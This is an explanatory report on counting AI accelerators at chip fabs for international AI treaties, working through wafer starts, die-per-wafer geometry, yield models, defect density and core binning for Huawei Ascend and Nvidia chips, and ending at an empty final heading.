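# Counting AI Accelerators at the Fab from Wafer Starts and Die Yield

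## How an AI accelerator is made and why a treaty would count them

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models. Its core is one or more dies, which are rectangular pieces of patterned silicon. A chip factory, or fab, makes many dies at a time on a round wafer. Large AI systems need tens of thousands of accelerators, and only a few fabs can make the dies for them. Several proposed international agreements on AI would therefore begin the count at the fab, where the operator already tracks how many wafers it processes and how many dies work.

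Suppose a fab declares that it started 10,000 wafers last month and that 40% of its dies worked. To work out how many accelerators it could have made, an inspector also needs to know how many dies fit on a wafer, how many go into each accelerator, and what share of accelerators survive assembly. The Ascend 910C, an accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, uses two large compute dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the number of dies per wafer at about 80 and reports that roughly 75% of 910Cs survive assembly. The 10,000 wafers would then hold 800,000 dies, of which 320,000 work. That is enough for 160,000 accelerators, of which 120,000 survive assembly. If the true yield was 60%, the fab could have made 180,000, and its declaration would have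 hidden 60,000 accelerators even though the wafer count was correct.

### One wafer through the line

Production begins with a blank disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Each blank that enters the production line is one wafer start, which the fab logs in its manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the line. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026), a blog post promoting this kind of software, lists functions that include keeping a full history of every lot (a batch of wafers that travel together), tracing individual dies, and storing and editing wafer maps. So the party that makes the declaration also holds the most detailed record of each wafer. The company that sold the blank has a less detailed record in its sales ledger.

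The fab then builds the circuits in layers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a photomask (a kind of stencil for one layer of the design), and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves bare. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that this takes hundreds of steps, nearly all of them automated, and that the machines process the wafer as a whole throughout. The unit of count is still the wafer. A wafer that breaks or is visibly faulty at inspection is scrapped with all its dies. Contamination and equipment faults also leave scattered defects that ruin single dies, but nobody has a full count of those at this stage.

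That count comes at wafer sort, the electrical test of every die on the uncut wafer. McLellan (2019), in *Known Good Die*, describes a tester that moves across the wafer and lowers a probe card, a jig of fine needles usually built for a single chip design, onto the dies. The results go into a digital wafer map, and according to AnySilicon, an industry website, some companies run the test partly to monitor the yield of the fab that makes their chips. Both the fab and its customer may therefore hold a copy of the results. Die yield is the share of dies that pass. On the example wafer, 32 pass and 48 fail.

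Those 48 failures are hard to audit because a dead die can look the same as a good one. The evidence that a die is dead is the map, which depends on the test limits somebody chose.

Dicing then cuts the wafer into separate dies. IAPS notes that patterned wafers typically go to a different facility for dicing and all later steps. Custody therefore often passes to a second company, which starts keeping its own records. Dies are also much easier to lose than wafers, because one wafer the size of a dinner plate becomes 80 pieces of under 7 square centimetres each.

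A die can also work only partly. Slight variations in the process make dies of the same design differ, as the online textbook *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains, and manufacturers sort them into product grades by speed, power use and number of working cores, a practice called binning. A die with some faulty cores may still be usable with those cores switched off. CSIS divides the output of an Ascend wafer into dies that work fully, dies that work with degraded performance, and dies that do not work at all. Its source could give a number only for the first group, about 16 of the 80. A declared yield can vary a good deal depending on whether the fab includes the second group.

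Packaging joins the compute dies to their memory. Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* describes a process in which machines place compute dies and memory stacks that have passed testing onto an interposer, a base layer that carries the wiring between them, and then bake the assembly to solder it together. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, sells this service as CoWoS. The packaging firm can count the dies and memory stacks going in and the packages coming out. One bad joint can waste two good compute dies and all the memory around them. Each 910C uses two compute dies, so the 32 good dies from the example wafer make 16 assemblies. At CSIS's 75% survival rate, 12 of those work.

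In the last steps, final test and burn-in, the maker runs the packaged chips at extreme temperatures and voltages so that those with hidden defects fail before a customer receives them. The chips that pass go onto circuit boards. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, use the word "accelerator" only for this finished device. A server typically holds four to eight of them.

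A manufacturer that traces individual dies can match a packaged part to its original wafer and its position on that wafer, as Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* describes. An inspector could use the same link to trace an accelerator back to a wafer map, but only if someone presents the part for inspection. A die that left the factory before packaging has no final test result to trace.

### Capacity, good dies and finished accelerators

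Public figures on chip output mix up three quantities, and converting one into another takes assumptions that the figures themselves rarely state.

Wafer capacity is the easiest figure to find. The OECD, which keeps a database of the world's fabs, defines it as the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month, regardless of chip type, yield or die size. It converts all capacity figures to 200 mm wafers, so 10,000 starts on 300 mm wafers would appear in its tables as 22,500. Actual starts fall below capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), ran at 93.7% utilisation in the second quarter of 2026.

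The capacity is also split among products. Fifteen Chinese designers of AI chips are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). ("7 nm" names a manufacturing generation and no longer matches any dimension on the chip.) The same lines make phone processors. A declaration of total wafer starts is therefore little use until the fab breaks it down by design.

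The number of good dies can be far smaller than the number produced. CSIS calculates that if SMIC used 50,000 wafers a month entirely for Ascend dies, which it thinks unlikely, SMIC would produce 4 million dies. At a 20% yield, 800,000 of them would work fully, enough for 400,000 910Cs. That figure excludes packaging losses, and applying CSIS's own 75% packaging yield would reduce it to 300,000.

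Even a reliable count of good dies does not determine the number of accelerators, because the older Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two of the same kind. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the 2.9 million Ascend dies TSMC made would supply 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The same dies could instead have made 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs.

Dies can also sit in storage. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Huawei also had a stockpile of TSMC dies, which they call a die bank. Yet they forecast only about 805,000 finished units from both sources, because Huawei lacked the memory for the rest. An inspector who compared dies made with accelerators shipped would find a large but innocent gap, and would have to count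 the dies in storage to account for it.

Production time also separates wafer starts from shipments. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, the research group Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator that uses its memory. If compute dies take about as long, the accelerators shipped in a given month come from wafers started months earlier. Epoch AI also warns that people use "chip" for both a single die and the complete packaged device. For a 910C, counts based on the two meanings differ by a factor of two.

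### Why states would want the count

One use for the count is to enforce a limit on AI computing power. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would start monitoring at fabrication and allow a cap on the number of AI chips made each year. Because accelerators differ so much in computing power, such a cap would also need a way to convert the count into a common measure of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s.

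The other use is to ensure that every new accelerator has agreed governance features. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a treaty under which each advanced AI chip must have certain design features, including a unique identifier, and each state must report where its chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes fab inspections to check for agreed on-chip measures and for unauthorised production. Neither a cap nor a feature requirement can be enforced on an undeclared chip, because the chip isn't counted toward the cap and inspectors don't know to check its identifier.

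Counting chips at the fab also matters because hidden chips are hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that if every new chip is monitored from the time it is made, the search for hidden computing power has to happen only once, when the agreement begins. They consider that search the weakest part of enforcement. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The fab in the opening example would make enough chips to fill a data centre of that size in a few days.

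Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect the missing chips to come from a secret fab, at least for now, because they judge such a plant too large and complex to build covertly. That shifts attention to known fabs. The first route to secret chips that Baker considers is under-reported production at declared machines.

### Why Huawei and SMIC are the hard case

For most of the world's accelerators, the count can be checked independently at several companies. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes the dies and dominates the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. The companies are in different countries, and each has commercial reasons to know exactly what it delivered and received. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in chip tracking largely because there are so few such companies.

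Much less of this is true of Ascend chips made at SMIC. US export controls bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at overseas fabs, so, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out, all Chinese production has to take place inside China. The designer, the foundry and, increasingly, the memory maker answer to a single government. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own the whole chain, from compute dies to memory and packaging, and is building its own fabs. If it succeeds, deliveries that two companies used to record on an invoice will become transfers within one company.

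Counting memory is only a partial second check. A 910C cannot work without its HBM, but Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's Ascend units of 2026, some 750,000, are a model called the 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful type of memory. The 950 series also has smaller compute dies, two of about 400 mm² each compared with two of about 665 mm² in the 910C, so more of them fit on a wafer and the 910C's dies-per-wafer figure does not apply.

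Outsiders also know less about the fabs themselves. The OECD thinks its data probably understate Chinese capacity, because transparency is limited and reports arrive late. The number of fabs to watch may also be growing. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts Hua Hong, a second Chinese producer, at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

At the 20% yield that CSIS reported for SMIC, four in five dies are not fully functional. A fab with that yield could hide a tenth of its good dies by reporting them as rejects, which would increase the number of reported rejects by only 2.5%.

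The International Atomic Energy Agency has long faced a similar problem in checking states' declared accounts of nuclear material against its own measurements. Measurement error alone leaves some discrepancy, known as material unaccounted for. Baker thinks verified accounts could also help with AI chips, but notes that uranium enrichment releases distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

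## Calculating dies per wafer and die yield

A fab's output of good dies equals its wafer starts, multiplied by the gross dies on each wafer and by the die yield. An inspector can check the gross dies with a ruler and some geometry. Die yield is harder. Engineers have had formulas for it since the 1960s, but every formula needs a measured defect density, and the fab does the measuring. (Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of course notes, treats scrapped wafers separately, as a loss of line yield, and the calculations below leave them out.)

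### Gross dies per wafer

Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of a die gives too high a count. As the textbook supplement *Integrated Circuit Cost* points out, the division ignores the border of the round wafer, where whole rectangular dies do not fit. The usual approximation subtracts a correction for that border:

N = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here N is the number of gross dies per wafer, d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The correction is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies that the edge cuts through. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) uses the same formula to predict how many working chips a given budget will buy.

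For a 300 mm wafer and Nvidia's H100 die, which measures about 814 mm², the formula gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or 63 dies. It gives 80 for the 665 mm² compute die of the Ascend 910C, which matches CSIS's figure, and 143 for the 400 mm² die of the Ascend 950. Compared with simply dividing the wafer's area by the die's area, losses at the wafer's edge reduce the count by 27% for the H100 but only 19% for the 950.

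A few other things take up space on a real wafer. Dies are separated by narrow lanes, called scribe lines, where the saw cuts. Films are uneven near the rim, so fabs leave a ring of a few millimetres unused, called the edge exclusion. Fabs also need space for small test circuits. According to Semiconductor Digest, chipmakers put these in the scribe lines where they can, but often have to give up some die positions, which reduces output more when the dies are large. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, has an online calculator that takes die width and height, scribe line width, edge exclusion and test sites as inputs.

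With those inputs, an exact count takes a few lines of code. Tom's Hardware gives the measured size of the 910B's compute die, which the 910C also uses, as 21.32 by 31.22 mm. If the scribe lines are 0.1 mm wide and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, 80 dies fit when four of them meet at the centre of the wafer. If the fab shifts the grid by half a die in each direction, so that one die sits on the centre, 85 fit. The formula is therefore about 6% too low for the better layout. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts for dies of different sizes and shapes, and gives coefficients that make them accurate enough for practical use.

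Instead of relying on a formula, an inspector can count the dies on one finished wafer, where the grid is visible, and then check a few other wafers of the same design. The remaining error is well under 1%. AnySilicon advises chip designers to get the final count from the foundry, because lane widths, margins and test structures differ between foundries. The figures below use 80 dies per wafer to match published estimates, but a real inspection should use the counted number.

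The number of gross dies per wafer also has a minimum, because a normal die has to fit inside the rectangular field that the photomask, or reticle, prints at one time. Epoch AI puts the resulting limit on die size at about 850 mm². About 60 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer, so a fab could not truthfully declare only 40 gross dies per wafer.

### From defect density to yield

The simplest yield model starts from the average number of killer defects per square centimetre, D0. A die with area A collects A × D0 of them on average. If the defects land independently of one another and are equally likely to land anywhere, the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a die has none is:

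Y = e^(−A·D0)

The model also counts a die as failed if it has a single defect anywhere. This underestimates the yield of usable dies for designs that can switch off faulty cores, but it is appropriate when only fully working dies pass the test.

| Compute die | Area | Gross dies | Yield at D0 = 0.10 | Yield at D0 = 0.14 | Yield at D0 = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8.14 cm² | 63 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
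| Ascend 910C | 6.65 cm² | 80 | 51% | 39% | 26% |
| Ascend 950 | 4.00 cm² | 143 | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The middle column is a reasonable starting point for SMIC, since Tsai and Li relay a report of nearly 40% yield for the 910C in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. At that defect density, a wafer gives about 32 good dies of the 910C's size or 82 of the 950's. With two dies per accelerator, and before packaging losses, that is enough for 16 of the older model or 41 of the newer one. Part of the gain comes from using less silicon per accelerator, but the total area of good silicon per wafer also rises, from about 210 cm² to 327 cm². Epoch AI thinks this is likely why Huawei moved to smaller dies.

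The difference in output would let a fab hide dies if nobody checked its breakdown of wafer starts by design. The fab could declare its Ascend 950 wafers as 910C wafers, report the number of good dies a 910C wafer normally yields, and leave 50 good dies per wafer unreported. Inspecting one of the wafers would reveal the false declaration.

### Clustering and the choice of model

Defects on real wafers tend to come in clusters. A scratch or a burst of particles can kill several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer undamaged. Clustering raises the yield because several defects on one die do no more harm than a single one. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of lecture slides on chip testing, shows a wafer with 22 dies, of which 12 are good when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are clustered.

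Yield can be much higher when defects are clustered than when they are spread evenly. Suppose a wafer of 910C dies averages 0.14 defects per cm², with none on one half and 0.28 per cm² on the other. Every die on the clean half works, as do 16% of those on the other half, so the overall yield is 58%. With the same number of defects spread evenly, it would be 39%.

Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, was the first to build this into a yield formula, while working at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The method is to let the defect density D vary from chip to chip according to some distribution f(D), and to average the Poisson yield over it:

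Y = ∫ e^(−A·D) f(D) dD

Each choice of f(D) gives a different model. The formula that engineers call Murphy's uses a triangular distribution running from zero to twice the average. Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, explained that the integral can be solved exactly for a bell curve, though people had thought it necessary to approximate the curve with a triangle. R. B. Seeds proposed an exponential distribution in 1967. Stapper (1973), in *Defect density distribution for LSI yield calculations*, instead measured how defect densities varied at IBM. They appeared to follow a gamma distribution, which leads to the negative binomial model. Stapper, Armstrong and Saji (1983), in *Integrated circuit yield statistics*, derived a general theory that includes many of the earlier models.

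For the 910C's die at D0 = 0.14, where A × D0, written λ, is 0.93, the models give the following results.

| Model | How defect density varies | Formula | Yield | Good dies out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Same everywhere | e^(−λ) | 39% | 32 |
| Murphy | Triangular | ((1 − e^(−λ))/λ)² | 42% | 34 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | Gamma | (1 + λ/α)^(−α) | 47% | 37 |
| Seeds | Exponential | 1/(1 + λ) | 52% | 41 |

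Output estimates based on the same defect density, die size and wafer count could still differ by 18% if one used the Poisson model and the other used the negative binomial model with α = 2.

The extra parameter, α, describes how strongly the defects cluster, with lower values meaning stronger clustering. Leachman notes that the negative binomial is practically the same as Seeds' model when α is 1 and as the Poisson model when α is 10 or more. Sources disagree on which value to use. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, give a typical range of about 0.3 to 7, which would put the yield of the 910C's die between 65% and 42%. Du and colleagues use 1 to 3 for one older process and 4 to 8 for another. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) cites 10 for 7 nm technology, with a defect density of 0.09. A fab could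 estimate α by comparing the mean and variance of the number of defects per die, but outsiders do not have those data.

There is good evidence that defects cluster. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* tested several models on wafer maps from an industrial partner, and the Poisson model consistently underestimated the true yield. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* checked a clustering model against 77,000 IBM microprocessors. As the model predicts, dies that had passed their test but came from an area of the wafer with many defective dies were more likely to fail early in use. Leachman considers the Poisson formula accurate for dies of up to about a quarter of a square centimetre, or where the average die has less than one defect. Accelerator dies are 16 to 33 times that size and average between 0.4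 and 1.6 defects each at the densities in the first table, so they are close to or past the point where the formula becomes unreliable.

The choice of yield model matters less to an inspector who already knows the yield of another die made on the same line. Suppose an inspector has verified a 40% yield for the 910C's die and wants to predict the yield of the 950's smaller die. From the 40% yield, the Poisson model gives a defect density of 0.14, and the negative binomial model with α = 2 gives 0.17. Using these densities, the models predict yields of 58% and 55% for the 950's die. The predictions are close because the error in estimating defect density from the first yield largely cancels when the same model is used to predict the second.

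The cancellation is weaker when the two dies differ a lot in size. The phone processors that SMIC makes on the same lines are much smaller than accelerator dies. If an inspector verified a yield of 85% on a phone processor of 1 cm², the Poisson model would predict 34% for the 910C's die and the negative binomial with α = 2 would predict 41%. The fab could report 34%, justify it with a textbook formula, and have a fifth more good dies than it declared. Inspectors should therefore verify yield on the accelerator wafers themselves wherever they can. Published yields for a process are a poor substitute because they typically refer to a standardised test chip, as Grunewald and Phenicie note.

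### How an error in defect density changes the output

Even with an agreed model, a small error in D0 makes a noticeable difference to the output of large dies. Taking the logarithm of the Poisson formula gives ln Y = −A·D0, and differentiating that gives:

dY/Y = −A · dD0

The relative error in output is the error in defect density multiplied by die area. An error of 0.02 per cm² changes output by about 16% for the H100's die, 13% for the 910C's and 8% for the 950's. The error is smaller if defects cluster. In the negative binomial model, this product is divided by 1 + A·D0/α, which reduces the error for the 910C's die from 13% to 9% at D0 = 0.14 and α = 2.

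An error of 0.02 defects per cm² is physically small. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so a density of 0.14 means 99 killer defects per wafer, and 0.02 is 14 of them. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers of the 910C's die and declares a density of 0.14. The Poisson formula gives about 315,000 good dies at that density, but 360,000 if the true density is 0.12. The 45,000 undeclared dies are enough for about 22,000 accelerators before packaging losses.

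Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. If each of the 800,000 dies independently had a 39% chance of working, the standard deviation of the total would be about 440 dies, or 0.14% of the good ones. The real standard deviation is larger because dies on one wafer and wafers in one batch tend to share problems, as Bogdanov and colleagues show. This variation still averages out over many batches, but a wrong defect density shifts the estimate for every wafer in the same direction, so doubling the number of wafers doubles the number of missing dies.

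The true defect density also changes over time. Fabs find and fix causes of failure as a process matures, so an honest declaration may be badly out of date within six months. In data that Leachman collected on three older generations of chips, the share of dies lost fell by an average of 4% to 6.5% a month. If a fab with a 39% yield improved at the slower of those rates, it would reach about 53% in six months and get a third more working dies from the same number of wafers. Those figures come from much smaller dies made around 2000, so they are only a rough guide to an accelerator line today. Still, if inspectors let a fab keep using an old yield, it could hide dies without inventing a false one.

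### The ceiling on output

Whatever the defect density, a fab cannot make more good dies than its wafer starts multiplied by gross dies per wafer. For 10,000 wafers of the 910C's die, that ceiling is 800,000, or 850,000 with the better layout. An inspector who has verified the wafer starts and counted the dies on a wafer can rely on this ceiling without trusting the fab's other declarations.

The ceiling can be far above the declared output. Declared output is wafer starts × gross dies × Y, so the ceiling is 1/Y times the declared output. At a yield of 90%, the ceiling is only 11% above the declaration, which gives the inspector a tight bound. At 57% it is 75% above, at 39% it is two and a half times the declared output, and at 20% it is five times. The bound is therefore loosest for low-yield fabs, and a fab that makes large dies on an immature process is close to the worst case.

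No real fab reaches this ceiling, so an inspector could set a lower one by assuming the best defect density that the fab could plausibly have reached. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* cites values for 7 nm technology that give a yield of 56% for the 910C's die. At that yield, 10,000 wafers could supply at most about 447,000 good dies, or 42% more than the fab declared at its stated yield of 39%. This bound is far more useful than 800,000, but it depends on a judgement about how good the fab's engineers are. The fab could dispute that judgement, or achieve a lower defect density than the inspector assumed and not disclose it.

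### Who measures the defect density

D0 has to be measured, because none of the formulas can supply it, and the methods that Leachman describes are all carried out inside the fab. Machines scan a sample of wafers at various points along the line and record where defects appear. Engineers then compare those maps with the final test results to learn what share of each type of defect kills a die. They also run electrical tests on the small circuits in the scribe lines. An outside party would need access to the production line, the test data and the chip's design to repeat this work.

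D0 is often just the yield in another form. Rearranging the Poisson formula gives D0 = −ln(Y)/A, so anyone with a yield and a die area can calculate a defect density. If a fab declares a 39% yield and offers a D0 of 0.14 as support, the inspector should ask where the 0.14 came from, because a D0 calculated from the declared yield is not evidence for that yield.

A wafer map gives a slightly better check. Leachman describes windowing, in which the analyst treats each pair of neighbouring dies as one die with twice the area, which counts as working only if both dies work. The analyst repeats this with groups of three, four and more, and calculates the defect density from how yield falls as the area grows. The calculation also separates out losses that do not depend on die area. An inspector could run it on the fab's maps and see whether the result agreed with the declared D0. But the fab also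 produced the maps, and if it marked good dies as failures, the calculation would just give a higher defect density.

Many dies also fail for reasons that have little to do with random defects. A film may be too thin near the wafer's rim, or a machine may drift out of adjustment for a week. Leachman calls these systematic losses and multiplies the yield formula by a separate factor for them. In a survey of chipmakers in 2002 and 2003, they were larger than the losses from background random defects in eight of the eleven products listed. In one worked example based on 755 wafers, the average yield was 43%, but it would have been 52% with random defects alone. A fab can therefore have a low defect density and still have a low yield, and an inspector who verified only the density could not tell why.

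A particle does no harm if it lands on an empty part of the die or is too small to bridge two wires. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products that combine several dies, therefore multiplies the defect density by the critical area, the part of the die where a defect would be fatal. If defects were harmless on a tenth of the 910C's die, its yield at D0 = 0.14 would rise from 39% to 43%. Calculating the critical area requires the chip's layout, which only Huawei and SMIC have.

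Even a fab has incomplete data on its own defects. In *Factorial Analysis and Forecasting of Integrated-Circuit Yield*, Baron, Takken and colleagues built a model at IBM to predict final yield from observed defects, but they had to fit it to data in which many defects were unclassified and some layers were not inspected. Some uncertainty in a declared D0 is therefore expected even from an honest fab, which makes deliberate misreporting harder to prove. Outsiders who want a reference value mostly have to rely on what fabs choose to publish. For instance, the chart in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* uses TSMC's own data.

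Inspectors could instead test some wafers themselves. Clustering makes this harder too, because dies on the same wafer tend to fail together, so a thousand dies from a few wafers give a less reliable yield estimate than a thousand dies from many. *The Impact of Clustered Defect Distributions in IC Fabrication* worked out sampling plans for clustered defects and found that they differ dramatically from plans based on the Poisson distribution. Inspectors who took their sample sizes from standard Poisson tables could easily be too confident in their own yield figure.

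## Binning, partly working dies and packaging losses

Inspectors who test a wafer themselves still have to decide what a die must do to pass. A die with one bad core out of 25 can go into a slightly slower accelerator, or into a full-speed one if the design includes a spare core. The maker sets its own standard for passing, so two honest testers could examine the same wafer and report very different yields.

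A die can also fail without having a dead core. Four in five dies from Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, miss their targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Possible reasons include defects and failure to reach the required frequency or voltage, and some of these dies could still go into lower-power or lesser products. A fab could deliberately lower its reported yield by raising the required frequency so that dies without defects fail.

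### Spare and disabled cores

An AI processor repeats the same core many times, so spares are easy to build in. According to CSIS, Nvidia disables faulty parts by blowing small electrical fuses on the die, so a defect usually lowers performance or removes a redundant part instead of making the chip unusable. CSIS describes designing chips to tolerate defects as nearly universal.

The full H100 die has 144 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (NVIDIA, 2022). The version for Nvidia's SXM server boards uses 132 of them and the PCIe card version uses 114, so a die can have 12 defective cores and still qualify for the SXM version, the better product. The SXM version also uses only 50 of the die's 60 MB of cache and ten of its twelve memory controllers.

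Huawei sells the Ascend 910B in at least four models, with between 20 and 25 active cores, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Photographs described in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* appear to show 25 cores on the die. CSET believes Huawei cut the top model, the 910B1, from 25 active cores to 24. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing AI models to run on Ascend chips, lists 24 active cores for the 910B2. CSET's performance figures imply 20 in each of the two lowest models.

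| Product | Cores on the die | Cores in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, SXM | 144 | 132 |
| Nvidia H100, PCIe | 144 | 114 |
| Ascend 910B1, original | 25 | 25 |
| Ascend 910B1, revised | 25 | 24 |
| Ascend 910B2 | 25 | 24 |
| Ascend 910B3 and 910B4 | 25 | 20 |
| Ascend 910C, each die | 25 | 24 |

The sources for the last row conflict. CSET found that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the best 910C, the total for two full dies, and later listed 24. CSET concluded that Huawei had reduced the 910C to the level of the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. But *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two dies with 24 cores each, so the later figure was probably per die and the real cut was probably from 50 cores to 48. By giving up 4% of the cores, Huawei could use any die with a single bad core.

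The number of cores physically on the die determines how many are spare. CSET considered two explanations for the 910B's low core counts. Huawei might have kept the 32 cores of the first Ascend 910 but been unable to activate more than 25 because of poor yield, or it might have designed a die with fewer cores. The photographs support the second explanation. If the die has 25 cores, as they suggest, a 24-core product has one spare, whereas a 32-core die would leave eight.

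The number of working cores can't be inferred from the number of active ones, because a maker can also switch off good cores. CSIS reports that Nvidia turned its A100 into the A800, a version it could legally sell to China, by blowing fuses that slowed the chip's connections to other chips. Those parts had no defect. A 20-core Ascend may likewise contain five bad cores, or five good ones that Huawei disabled to fill an order for the cheaper model.

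### How the threshold changes the yield

Suppose a die has n equal cores and a product needs at least k of them. The die also has a shared area, such as memory controllers and the wiring between cores, in which any defect is fatal. If Y_s is the chance that the shared area has no defect and p is the chance that a given core works, the share of usable dies is:

Y(k) = Y_s × Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

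C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cores out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly i cores work. *Theseus* (2024), a design study for wafer-sized processors, uses the same sum to calculate how many spare cores to include. More spares raise the yield but take up area that could otherwise do useful work.

This example uses a 665 mm² die, the size of the 910C's, with a defect density of 0.138 per cm² and an assumed 60% of its area in 25 equal cores. The remaining 266 mm² is shared area, which has a 69% chance of having no defect under the simple Poisson model. Each core covers about 16 mm² and has a 97.8% chance of working. All 25 cores work on 58% of dies, and exactly 24 work on another 32%. Multiplying these shares by the 69% for the shared area gives the second column of the table.

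| Working cores required | Dies that pass | Out of 80 dies | Dies that pass if defects cluster (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 32 | 47% |
| 24 | 62% | 50 | 65% |
| 23 | 68% | 54 | 70% |
| 20 | 69% | 55 | 71% |

Relaxing the requirement from 25 cores to 20 raises the count from 32 dies to 55 on the same wafer, a 73% increase. Most of the gain comes from accepting a single bad core. After that, the yield levels off just under 70% because the remaining dies have a defect in the shared area, which spare cores can't fix.

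The largest possible gain is a factor of e^(f·A·D0), where f is the share of the die that the cores occupy. This factor is 1.73 for the illustrative die. CSET's measurements of the first Ascend 910 imply a lower f for that chip, since its 32 cores of 5.7 mm² each fill only 40% of the 456 mm² compute die. With f at 40%, the factor falls to 1.44. An inspector could measure f directly from a photograph of the die.

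Chipmakers commonly include spare rows in the caches. These let a die survive some defects in its shared area, so they raise the yield at every threshold and leave the ratio between thresholds about the same.

If cores also fill 60% of Nvidia's H100 die, the same calculation at a defect density of 0.14 implies that 63% of dies would be good enough to sell as one of the two H100 products, though only 32% would be free of defects. The average die would have less than one bad core, so random defects alone do not explain why Nvidia allows for 12. The allowance presumably also covers slow or power-hungry cores and the higher defect rates of early production.

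The factor also grows with defect density, so a fab with poor yield gains the most from a looser threshold. This may explain part of a disagreement about SMIC's yield. CSIS's sources put the yield of the 910B's die at 20%, while the Financial Times reported about 40% for SMIC's AI chips in February 2025. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with degraded performance. On the illustrative layout, if 20% of a wafer's dies were perfect, 40% would have at most one bad core, so both figures could describe the same wafers.

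The match is less close if CSIS's 20% already includes some dies with a bad core. CSIS counts a die as fully functional if it has no defects that hurt performance, and one dead core out of 25 doesn't hurt a product that uses 24. If 20% of dies have at least 24 working cores, then under the same layout 36% have at least 20. The threshold could still account for most of the gap, though CSIS's sources say the higher figure is simply wrong.

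### Where the formula is weak

The binomial sum assumes that cores fail independently, which is wrong when defects cluster. *Yield Modeling with Redundancy* shows that clustering can substantially change the yield of systems with spare parts. The last column of the table accounts for clustering by varying the defect density from die to die around an average of 0.138. More dies are then perfect, and the gain from relaxing the threshold to 20 cores falls from 73% to 52%.

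The model has to account for defect clustering across the whole die. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates the yield of each core with the negative binomial model, but for a core as small as 16 mm², the Poisson model gives almost the same yield. Whether one core's failure makes its neighbour more likely to fail matters more, and a binomial sum that treats cores as independent leaves this out even if the yield of each core is correct.

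A working core is also useless if it cannot exchange data with the others. The same study therefore simulates faults in the cores and in the routers that connect them, and finds the largest connected group of working cores. The chip passes only if that group is large enough, so counting all working cores would overstate the yield.

The simple version of the formula may be missing something, because it doesn't easily explain the two lowest 910B models. In the illustration, only about 1% of dies have three, four or five bad cores and a sound shared area, and a company is unlikely to build two product grades around so few dies. Huawei may have had a much higher defect density or strongly clustered defects, or it may have sold dies as 20-core models because of speed, power or price.

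### Declaring a threshold or counting by capacity

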